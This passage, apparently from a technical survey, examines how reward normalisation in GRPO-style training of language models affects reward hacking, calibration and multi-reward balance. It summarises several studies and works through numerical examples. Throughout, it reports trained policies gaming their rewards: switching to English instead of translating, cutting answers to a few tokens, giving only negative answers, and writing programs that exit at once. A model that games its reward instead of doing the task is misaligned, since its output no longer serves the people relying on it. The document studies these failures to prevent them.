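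Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, supply both a model of the noise and such a comparison. They write each score as true quality plus random error,

$$r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \sigma_r^2\approx\text{Var}(f)+\tau^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the true quality of response $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the error and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the error. After division, every prompt contributes the same variance, whether it comes from quality or from error.

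Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on two prompts. On prompt A, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, so error makes up 1% of the variance. On prompt B, the responses are about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in true quality, so error makes up 80%. With z-scores, both prompts have equal weight, and error accounts for about 40% of the combined variance of the advantages. With mean-only advantages, prompt B has little influence and the error's share is about 2%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation gives less weight to the prompt on which the ranking is mostly chance, but it does not make the ranking on either prompt more accurate.

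Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, using a reward model to score the responses. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a set of creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. Variety also increased slightly. In a version that also rewarded variety, removing the division helped on AlpacaEval but not on creative writing, where the win rate went from 69.7% to 68.8%, well within the margin of error. All of these runs beat the untrained model's 31.9% on AlpacaEval, so here the division reduced the gains from training but did not cause a collapse.

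A language model that grades answers can cause the same problem. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model to search the web. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and sometimes gave the same answer different grades. If one response in a group of 16 scores higher than the other 15, which tie, it gets an advantage of 3.75 whether it leads by 1.0 or, through partial credit, by only 0.1. The team had chosen difficult questions, so groups with a lone high score were common.

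Chang and colleagues therefore dropped the division for this stage. In two runs that differed only in this setting, the one that only subtracted the mean scored higher at every matched evaluation, with scores between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run that also divided. The comparison shows that the division can hurt performance when grades are noisy, though they did not design it to detect reward hacking.

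### How the division produces overconfidence

For a single prompt, dividing by the spread usually leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. The direction can change when a random event affects the whole group's scores, because the spread then depends on the event. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied a case where the model predicts the probability $q$ of an event. The reward is $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it does not. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so the reward itself has no loophole.

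In this example, an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the group contains three predictions. The averages in the last two columns weight the two outcomes by 0.8 and 0.2.

| Stated probability | Reward if it happens | Reward if it does not | Average mean-only advantage | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.16 | −0.82 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −0.27 | 0.67 |

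Mean-only advantages favour the correct prediction. Z-scores also divide by the standard deviation, which creates an incentive, absent from the reward itself, to make the most overconfident prediction. When the event does not happen, the three rewards have a standard deviation of 1.28, so the division shrinks the heavy penalty for stating 0.99. When the event happens, the standard deviation is only 0.09, so the division enlarges the tiny bonus for stating 0.99.

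The experiments matched this reasoning. On synthetic data, GRPO with z-scores pushed predictions to the lowest or highest probability allowed. The calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.239 with z-scores and 0.002 when advantages were computed by only subtracting the group mean. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect in real CRISPR experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with z-scores and 0.036 with mean subtraction alone. Accuracy was 67% with z-scores and 68% without them, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

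Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about the size of penalties. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted users to be able to set a required accuracy $p$ in the prompt, with the model declining to answer when it is less sure than that. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-p/(1-p)$, which is −1 for a target of 50% and −9 for a target of 90%. If half of a group answers wrongly and half declines, the z-scores are −1 and 1 for both targets. Subtracting only the mean gives the wrong answers an advantage of −0.5 for the 50% target and −4.5 for the 90% target. During training, most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the z-scores carried almost no information about the size of the penalty.

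An earlier method that used z-scores produced almost the same behaviour at every accuracy target. After He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, their model declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. Without the division, the largest penalties could dominate training, so they also multiplied all rewards by a factor that gradually approached $1-p$ over the run. This eventually reduces the penalty for a wrong answer at the 90% target from 9 to 0.9. The improvement therefore comes from a combination of changes, although the algebra shows that the z-scores had removed the signal.

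### The case for dividing

The division also has a theoretical defence in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026), which interprets it as a step size that adapts to each prompt. The analysis uses local curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A longer step is safe when the gradient changes slowly. Ge and Liang link curvature to the variance of the rewards, so dividing by the spread lengthens the steps where the gradient is steadier. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than an unnormalised policy gradient, and that the gain depends on the average within-prompt spread.

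When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes intuitive sense because it gives rare successes extra weight, which can speed up learning on hard prompts. Without the division, these prompts would contribute little until the policy had begun to solve them.

The practical benefit is modest, however. With a 7B model, Ge and Liang found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation schemes, which fits their prediction that the division helps only when the training is sufficiently heterogeneous. Li and colleagues also saw little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

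Whether the defence applies depends on what produces the spread. When the spread comes from successes and failures, a small one means that one of the two outcomes is rare and deserves attention, but when it comes from a side reward or an inconsistent judge, a small one means that the responses are about equally good. The formula divides by the spread in both cases. Wang accepts the argument for dividing when the spread reflects the task, and warns about groups where a side reward dominates.

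### Removing or containing the amplification

Mean-only advantages are the simplest remedy and have the most experimental support. They restore the effect of coefficients and penalty sizes but don't remove the incentive created by a bad side reward. When every response in a group fails, the shortest wrong answer still gains probability, though more slowly. Yu's mean-only runs on GSM8K ended with responses averaging 151 to 202 tokens, while the same model began at about 270 in another of Yu's experiments.

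A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of common training techniques on mathematics, recommends this combination. Suppose that half the groups in a batch are evenly split between rewards of 1 and 0, and the other half are all-fail groups in which a side reward produces a standard deviation of 0.01. The batch's standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.15, while a response one standard deviation above the mean of an all-fail group gets about 0.02 instead of 1. Multiplying every reward in the batch by 10 leaves these advantages unchanged, whereas it would make mean-only advantages 10 times larger.

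This protection disappears if every response in the batch fails, because the side reward then supplies the whole standard deviation and its coefficient cancels again. Training on problems far beyond the policy's ability could produce such batches. Wang tested REINFORCE++, which uses a batch-wide scale, with the same prediction reward that had ruined the GRPO runs. It did not collapse, but it reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% without the prediction reward. GiGPO, which groups the data differently but still divides within groups, did collapse. Each result comes from a single run.

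Filtering by task outcome keeps the z-scores but drops groups in which every response succeeded or every response failed. The filter has to use the outcome, not the total reward. Yu tested both in the official training software for DAPO, which samples new prompts to replace dropped groups. When the filter used total reward, small differences in length made nearly every all-fail group seem informative, so the software never needed to sample extra prompts, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%. When the filter used correctness, the software sampled again in 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%. Filtering by total reward is a documented option and produced no warning, although DAPO's published recipe uses correctness.

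The filter tolerates some mistakes in the outcome check. When Yu randomly reversed about 15% of the verdicts and corrected for the errors, accuracy on GSM8K was still 75.6%. But filtering can discard a lot of data. In Wang's household tasks, it removed 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, and the run finished about 10 points below ordinary training.

Filtering also requires an outcome separate from the rest of the reward. A policy trained only on a reward model's scores or on its own certainty has no such outcome, which leaves mean-only advantages or a batch-wide scale. With mean-only advantages, updates shrink as the scores within a group converge, so noise has less influence late in training.

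## Several rewards in one group

Dividing by the spread is easier to justify when training combines rewards in different units. MO-GRPO normalises each reward before adding them together, which keeps a reward with a wide range from outweighing the others. But this also gives every reward the same importance, which developers rarely want.

### How the widest score takes over

The earlier example with four responses contained one hugely inflated style score. In the group below, style simply varies more than correctness.

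| Response | Correctness | Style score | Advantage, normalising the sum | Advantage, normalising each reward first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | −0.96 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 50 | 0.73 | 1.70 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −1.01 | −1.98 |
| D | 0 | 60 | 1.24 | 0.26 |

The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 17.9 for style. Normalising the sum gives the highest advantage to D, an incorrect response, and gives A an advantage almost as low as C's even though A is correct. Normalising each reward separately puts B first, a correct response with a style score nearly as high as D's.

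*MO-GRPO* describes the imbalance as a correlation between each reward and the advantage. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ and $\sigma$ for that of the sum. Normalising the sum gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(R_i,\hat A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

which is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$ when the rewards are uncorrelated. Two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. After separate normalisation, each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.71 for two.

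In the example, correctness has a correlation of −0.11 with the first set of advantages, so the update slightly discourages correct responses. With separate normalisation, both rewards have a correlation of 0.66 with the advantages. Mean-only advantages do not help, because dividing every value in a group by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged.

### Bandits, translation and instructions

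The first experiment in *MO-GRPO* was a bandit problem in which a small network repeatedly chose among 50 options with hidden values. Each of the three rewards was the chosen option's value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. However, the same option has the highest average for all three rewards, so the policy could not gain on one at the expense of another. The noisiest reward obscured the others, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

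The translation experiment did produce reward hacking. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and another for readability (jReadability). The readability scores varied more. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's translations with those of the untrained model.

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
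|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all, answering in simple English. It also failed this way when translating into Chinese, where 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% before training. The failure depended on the base model, since with two others GRPO improved Japanese translation, though by less than MO-GRPO did.

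Two further runs help explain the benefit. In the first, adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability reward cut GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%. Repairing the loophole therefore worked nearly as well as changing the normalisation, which gave MO-GRPO a win rate of 74.0%. In the second, each reward was normalised with a fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once from older translation data. This also prevented reward hacking, and *MO-GRPO* concludes that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, fixed values must be measured separately and can become wrong when the type of text changes.

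The instruction-following experiment combined a reward model that tends to score long answers higher with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised the Qwen model's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. The paper counts this as the best outcome for conflicting rewards, but without an independent measure of quality, the result could reflect either a good compromise or a lack of learning.

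### Different combinations with the same advantage

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a different argument for separate normalisation. Suppose a group contains two responses, each of which can earn 0 or 1 on each of two rewards, and one response earns nothing. If the rewards are summed before normalisation, the other response gets the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both, because a z-score in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference. If each reward is normalised before summing, a response that earned both gets twice the advantage of one that earned only one.

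GDPO then adds the separate z-scores and normalises the sums again over the whole batch. The sums in each group already add up to zero, so this last step only divides them all by the same number. The division keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

Separate normalisation still cannot distinguish every combination of rewards. For example, if two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, the second reward is 1 minus the first, so its z-scores are the negatives of the first reward's. The two z-scores for each response therefore sum to zero, although Liu and colleagues claim that the advantages in this group are nonzero. If the rewards are for correctness and brevity, a long correct answer and a short wrong one get the same advantage.

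Liu and colleagues first trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of outputs correctly formatted, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With mean-only advantages, accuracy was 29.3% and no output had the correct format, probably because the two rewards have different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in the format reward, which helps here because the developers want the model to earn that reward.

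They then trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so they were already on the same scale. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5B model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness recovered better with GDPO, whose final accuracy on AIME was 29.4%, compared with 23.1% for GRPO and 29.8% before training. GDPO therefore shortened answers with little lasting loss of accuracy, although the model still learned the easier reward first.

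The obvious way to prioritise correctness is to weight the rewards. GDPO multiplies each reward's z-score by its weight, so normalisation does not cancel the weights, even in groups where every response fails. But when Liu and colleagues reduced the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a 7B model's behaviour barely changed. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, the same condition gave 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of responses over the limit.

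### Judging the reasoning of correct answers only

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar condition into the normalisation. It combines an outcome score of 0 or 1 for the final answer with a process score of 0, 0.5 or 1, which a language model gives for the quality of the reasoning. It computes outcome z-scores over the whole group but process z-scores over the correct responses only, and wrong responses get a process advantage of zero. If every answer is correct, the outcome advantages are all zero, but differences in the process scores still provide a signal.

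The process score was easy to exploit when used alone. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with GRPO's usual z-scores, responses kept getting longer and the score rose to its maximum of 1. Accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench first reached 44.0% but later fell, dropping from 29.6% to 2.4% in the 100 steps after step 600. Training on the outcome alone peaked at 46.3%, and PAPO reached 51.3%. A version that computed process z-scores over the whole group, with wrong answers scored as 0, reached 49.6%.

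The choice of responses to compare mattered far more when Tan and colleagues replaced the process score with a length score. Final accuracy was 40.5% when they normalised the length score over correct responses only, but collapsed to 1.7% when they normalised it over the whole group. Both runs limited the size of every advantage, but only whole-group normalisation could reward a wrong answer for its length.

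However, PAPO's protection depends on group size. In a group of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used, even the worst-reasoned correct answer has a higher advantage than a wrong one. But suppose a group of 16 has eight correct answers, one of which has a lower process score than the other seven. That answer's outcome advantage is 1 and its process advantage is −2.65, so its total is −1.65, compared with −1 for the wrong answers. The update then discourages this correct answer more strongly than a wrong one, even if its flaw is minor.

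### Preferences with several dimensions

Separate normalisation can also apply within a single preference model. Umer and colleagues replace the usual single score with a model that compares responses along three learned dimensions, which roughly correspond to contrasts such as helpfulness against verbosity. For each dimension, their method averages a response's margins over the other responses in the group and converts the averages to z-scores. It then adds the three z-scores, using positive weights $\lambda_l$ that depend on the prompt.

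An exploit that gains on one dimension $l^*$ and loses on the others gets a lower advantage than a balanced response only if

$$\sum_{l\neq l^*}\lambda_l\,(\text{loss on } l)\;>\;\lambda_{l^*}\,(\text{gain on } l^*).$$

With three equally weighted reward dimensions, an exploit that gains 2 on one and loses 1.2 on each of the others lowers a response's advantage. If it loses only 0.8 on each, the advantage rises. Computing a separate z-score for each dimension limits the possible gain, which makes it easier for the losses to outweigh it, but the exploit must still lower the scores on the other dimensions.

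The policy won 56.5% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, nearly 15 points more than the GRPO run with a single-number reward model. Using one common scale for all three dimensions lowered the win rate by about 4 points and lengthened the average response from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens. Umer and colleagues also used a controller that detected when one dimension began to dominate, then reduced its weight and tightened the KL penalty. With normalisation but no controller, the win rate declined in longer training, and by the fifth epoch it was 8.65 points lower than with the controller.

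### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li and colleagues, October 2026), a reply to methods such as MO-GRPO, argues that treating rewards equally favours whichever is easier to earn, even when each reward is sensible by itself. Its mathematical model has a main reward, such as correctness, and a side reward, such as brevity, each either 0 or 1. For one prompt, the policy chooses between a shortcut that aims at the side reward, an honest attempt at the main reward, and a null action that earns nothing.

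| Behaviour | Earns both | Side reward only | Main reward only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | $\eta$ | $1-\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | $\eta$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ is the chance that one response satisfies both rewards, and $\rho$ is the chance that an honest attempt otherwise succeeds. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the shortcut always earns the side reward and earns the main one 10% of the time, so its total reward averages 1.10. The honest attempt averages 1.01 because it sometimes fails and earns nothing. If correctness is worth nine times as much as brevity, the true values are 0.19 for the shortcut and 0.83 for the honest attempt.

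The theorem states that GRPO's probability of choosing the shortcut tends to 1 from any starting policy. It requires $\eta$ and $\rho$ to be below 1, and it covers any way of combining the rewards that treats them alike, never gives a lower combined reward for earning more of them, and gives a higher one for earning one than for earning none. It also assumes that the policy follows the average update exactly, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty. The proof uses the fact that a response's z-score never falls when its own reward rises. The shortcut's reward is at least as high as the honest attempt's in every case and higher whenever the attempt fails, so its average advantage is higher.

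The model assumes that the side reward is easier to earn, and the theorem does not bound the number of updates required. From one unfavourable start, with $\eta=0.8$ and $\rho=0.5$, the shortcut needed about a million updates to reach 99%.

MO-GRPO falls outside the theorem, because separate z-scores can give different advantages to a response that earns only the main reward and one that earns only the side reward. This can make reward hacking worse than normalising the sum does. Suppose the main reward is for correctness and the side reward is for brevity. A group contains seven honest attempts, all long and six of them correct, and one short wrong answer. Normalising the sum gives an advantage of 0.38 to each response that earned a reward. Separate normalisation gives 0.20 to each correct answer and 0.91 to the short wrong one, because only one response earned the brevity reward, which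 makes its z-score large. The long wrong answer gets −2.11, so the advantages of the seven honest attempts add up to −0.91.

In numerical calculations with $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO always ended with the shortcut when $\eta$ was below 0.18. At $\eta=0.1$, it reached the shortcut faster than GRPO, in 7,186 updates instead of 10,235. Above 0.18, the result depended on the starting policy, and separate normalisation sometimes preserved the honest attempt where GRPO did not.

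### Normalised rewards that lose correctness

Li and colleagues then trained language models for 500 steps on mathematics and programming. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B as pass@4, the chance that at least one of four responses is correct.

| Side reward | Untrained | Correctness only | Plain addition | MO-GRPO | Gated side reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.581 |
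| Negative final answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.632 |
| Program under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Program under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.123 | 0.585 |

MO-GRPO did about as badly as plain addition. With the brevity reward, its responses shrank to nine tokens, which left room for a guess but no working. In the second row, which imitates a flawed grader, every final answer became negative, although only about 5% of the true answers are negative. Under the 3 ms limit, which no correct program met, most programs exited immediately. The result for negative answers also held for Llama-3.1-8B, where pass@4 fell from 0.873 before training to 0.075 after training with MO-GRPO.

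All the rewards in these experiments were 0 or 1, so MO-GRPO had no difference in units to correct. In the translation experiment, the rewards had very different scales and none clearly took priority, so the two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, but its batch-wide division leaves the relative sizes of MO-GRPO's advantages within a batch unchanged, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better. GDPO's milder results on mathematics are probably due more to the 4,000-token limit, which left room for a real solution, than to this division.

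Giving the side reward a smaller weight was unreliable here too. Weighting correctness at 0.9 and the negative-answer reward at 0.1 before adding them kept pass@4 at 0.616 for Qwen3-4B, but the 1.7B model scored 0.040.

### Crediting the side reward only after the main one

Li and colleagues' remedy is a gate, which pays the side reward only when the main reward is met. Write $R_P$ for the main reward, $R_A$ for the side reward and $\lambda$ for the weight of the bonus:

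$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. A short wrong answer has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage is never positive. Under the same assumptions as before, Li and colleagues prove that the honest attempt now wins from any starting policy and for any positive $\lambda$, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

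On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, the gate had a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for plain addition. Its responses were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was about five points lower. The exact bonus mattered little. When Li and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, accuracy on a single attempt stayed between 25% and 28%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone.

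With $\lambda=1$, the formula is half the reward that Liu and colleagues had already used, which was the sum of correctness and the conditional length reward. GRPO's z-score cancels the factor of one half, so both rewards give identical advantages. The newer work adds the proof, the comparison with other methods and a procedure for choosing the main reward.

A stricter rule that gives credit only when a response earns both rewards did not work. It reached 0.219 with the brevity reward, because a long correct answer got no credit while a short lucky guess got full credit. The gate has to keep rewarding correct answers even when they miss the other reward.

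To choose the main reward, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and select the reward that changes the model least. They measure the change with a KL divergence on text from the trained copy. This divergence is large when the copy has adopted behaviour that the original almost never produced. The procedure selected correctness in every setting they tested. They caution that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward agrees with the true goal. The gate also cannot repair a faulty main reward, and would have opened for every list of train names that the faulty verifier accepted.

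Developers can combine the gate with separate normalisation, as in the GDPO run that reached 57.7%. In the four-response example, separate normalisation gave the wrong but stylish response D an advantage of 0.26, above the 0.02 of the correct but plain response A. Comparing style only between the correct responses, as PAPO does with reasoning, changes the advantages to 0 for A, 2 for B and −1 for both C and D. Separate normalisation makes the units of the style score irrelevant, but the developer's added condition gives correctness priority. When a policy is trained only on learned scores, there may be no score reliable enough to use for such a condition. Separate normalisation can still stop one score from dominating because of its scale, but it gives an exploited score the same weight as the rest.

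## Extreme scores: fixed caps, ranks and robust scales

The proposed defence is meant for groups that contain one extreme score. The eight scores used earlier were 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23. If the last response exploits the reward model and scores 103 instead, the mean rises from 20.5 to 30.5 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 27.4.

| Response | Z-score if the top score is 23 | Z-score if the top score is 103 | Min-max if the top score is 103 |
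|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.67 | −0.46 | 0 |
| 19 | −1.00 | −0.42 | 0.012 |
| 20 (two responses) | −0.33 | −0.38 | 0.024 |
| 21 (two responses) | 0.33 | −0.35 | 0.035 |
| 22 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.047 |
| Top response | 1.67 | 2.64 | 1 |

The exploit's z-score is 2.64, just below the maximum of 2.65 for a group of eight, and raising its raw score to 1,003 would add less than 0.01. This cap limits the exploit's advantage, but that advantage is still the highest in the group. The exploit also compresses the differences between the other seven responses, whose z-scores now span 0.15 instead of 2.67 and whose min-max values all fall below 0.05. The three responses that scored 21 or 22 previously gained probability but now lose it nearly as fast as the response that scored 18.

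Li and colleagues, who designed a robust alternative called RoVR-GSPO, proved that in any group of $G \geq 3$ responses, as one score moves away from the rest, the z-scores of all the others approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$ and the differences between them shrink to zero. For a group of eight, that limit is −0.38.

Reward models are prone to extreme scores because their usual training loss has no minimum. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) write this loss as $\log(1+e^{-\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The loss keeps falling as $\delta$ grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart.

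### Clipping the reward, the advantage or the ratio

Training code can clip three different quantities, with different effects.

Clipping the raw reward replaces any score above a cap with the cap before the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation. This limits how much one response can distort those statistics. With a cap of 25, the exploit's score drops from 103 to 25 and its advantage falls to 2.14. The z-scores of the other seven responses again span about 2.

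Clipping advantages after normalisation limits how strongly one response can affect an update, but it does not restore the differences between the other responses that normalisation has already compressed. If the algorithm limits advantages to between −1 and 1, the exploit's advantage falls from 2.64 to 1, while the others stay between −0.46 and −0.31.

Niu and colleagues clip advantages according to a verifier's verdict, with a minimum of −0.001 for correct responses and a maximum of 0.001 for incorrect ones. An incorrect response therefore gains almost nothing from a high score, provided the verifier marks it as incorrect. The protection comes from the verdict, as with the gate in the previous section.

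Clipping applies to the probability ratio rather than the scores. It limits the incentive to keep changing a token's probability within one batch, but only on one side. For each token, the objective uses the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho)A$, where $\rho$ is the ratio and $A$ the advantage. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.31 and other updates have made it five times as likely. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the two values are −1.55 and −0.37, so the objective uses the unclipped value, −1.55. Tian and colleagues conclude that bounded advantages alone do not bound the later updates on a batch. In one experiment, they added a second clip that limits the unclipped value to three times the advantage.

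### Why a fixed cap can end the incentive

With a cap of 22, the exploit ties with the best honest response, and both get an advantage of 1.23. If the policy improves until every response to the prompt scores at least 22, all the capped scores are equal and the updates on that prompt stop. Raising a score from 22 to 103 then leaves its advantage at zero, whether or not advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

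A z-score has no such stopping point. It limits a response's distance from the rest of its group, so some response has a positive advantage until all the rewards in the group are equal.

A fixed cap works this way only if honest responses can reach it. In the example, a cap of 25 still leaves the exploit ahead, while a cap of 20 makes six of the eight responses tie, so the policy cannot learn that an answer scoring 22 is better than one scoring 20. The developer has to choose a level above which higher scores no longer mean better answers, and that level may differ between prompts.

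A cap also doesn't discourage an exploit that earns the maximum reward more reliably than honest work does. The verifier in the train puzzles already capped its reward at 1, but if listing the trains correctly is easier for a policy than finding a rule, the policy will earn that 1 more often by listing them.

### Fixed and moving caps in practice

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to limit or rescale a learned reward. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model, on a general set of user prompts. Lower fixed caps reduced the final proxy reward and raised the policy's win rate against the model it started from (a cap of 5, for example, replaces every score above 5 with 5).

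They also tested methods that use running statistics, which are updated during training. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one epoch of training. A score of 50% means the trained model did no better than the starting model.

| Reward | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Running z-score | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
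| Running min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The z-scored and clipped runs failed as completely as the run with raw scores. With running statistics, the clip's ceiling rises whenever the policy's average score rises, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by raising that average. This probably explains why the clip failed even though fixed ceilings had helped.

Min-max scaling did much better than z-scores, although both only shift and stretch the score. This is probably because dividing by the whole range gives much smaller rewards than dividing by the standard deviation. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so a smaller reward makes the penalty relatively heavier. If this is right, the benefit would not carry over to GRPO, which divides out the scale of the reward and applies the KL penalty separately. These runs did not normalise within groups, so they are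 more direct evidence about rescaling in general than about GRPO.

### A sigmoid as a soft cap

The best method in the table, which Fu and colleagues call Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one from the reference model:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

Here $r$ is the response's raw score and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If the reference scores 20, a response that scores 18 gets 0.12, a score of 20 gets 0.5, 22 gets 0.88 and 103 gets almost exactly 1. If the reward model was trained on pairs of answers, this value is its estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference.

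The curve is steepest where a response scores the same as the reference, which is about where the policy starts, and flattens as scores rise. Fu and colleagues chose this shape because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. The estimated preference matched a separate judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that. Leaving out the reference score made results clearly worse, but one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

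Unlike a group's mean, the reference model does not change during training, so a policy that already scores far above it can gain little more reward.

When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second epoch, the win rate with running min-max fell, while PAR's stayed high. They also compared PAR with raw scores on other models, using a second set of prompts. With PPO, the raw-score run on Gemma2-9B collapsed to a win rate of zero, but the PAR run remained stable. The contrast was similar on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. PAR had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate, so its main benefit was that developers could train longer without losing quality.

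### How a later z-score revives a saturated reward

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on PPO's critic, a second network that predicts poorly when rewards are large and variable. GRPO has no critic. It also applies its z-score after the sigmoid, which undoes part of the sigmoid's flattening.

Suppose the policy has improved so much that its eight responses, still scoring from 18 to 23, far outscore a reference response at 10. The sigmoid gives values from 0.99966 to 0.999998, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. If we only subtracted the mean, every advantage would be within 0.0003 of zero, and training on this prompt would practically stop. Also dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages to between −2.48 and 0.68.

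| Score | Sigmoid value | Mean-only advantage | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.999665 | −0.00026 | −2.48 |
| 19 | 0.999877 | −0.00005 | −0.47 |
| 20 (two responses) | 0.999955 | 0.00003 | 0.27 |
| 21 (two responses) | 0.999983 | 0.00006 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.999994 | 0.00007 | 0.64 |
| 23 | 0.999998 | 0.00007 | 0.68 |

The sigmoid still pulls the highest scores close together, so most of the update pushes the policy away from the lowest-scoring response. But the update is full-size again, and the highest-scoring response still has the highest advantage.

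If a group contains only two distinct scores, the sigmoid does not change their z-scores. Suppose seven honest responses score 5 points above the reference and one exploit scores 50 points above it. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.993 and almost exactly 1. The exploit's z-score is 2.65 with or without the sigmoid, because any two distinct values in the same proportions give the same z-scores.

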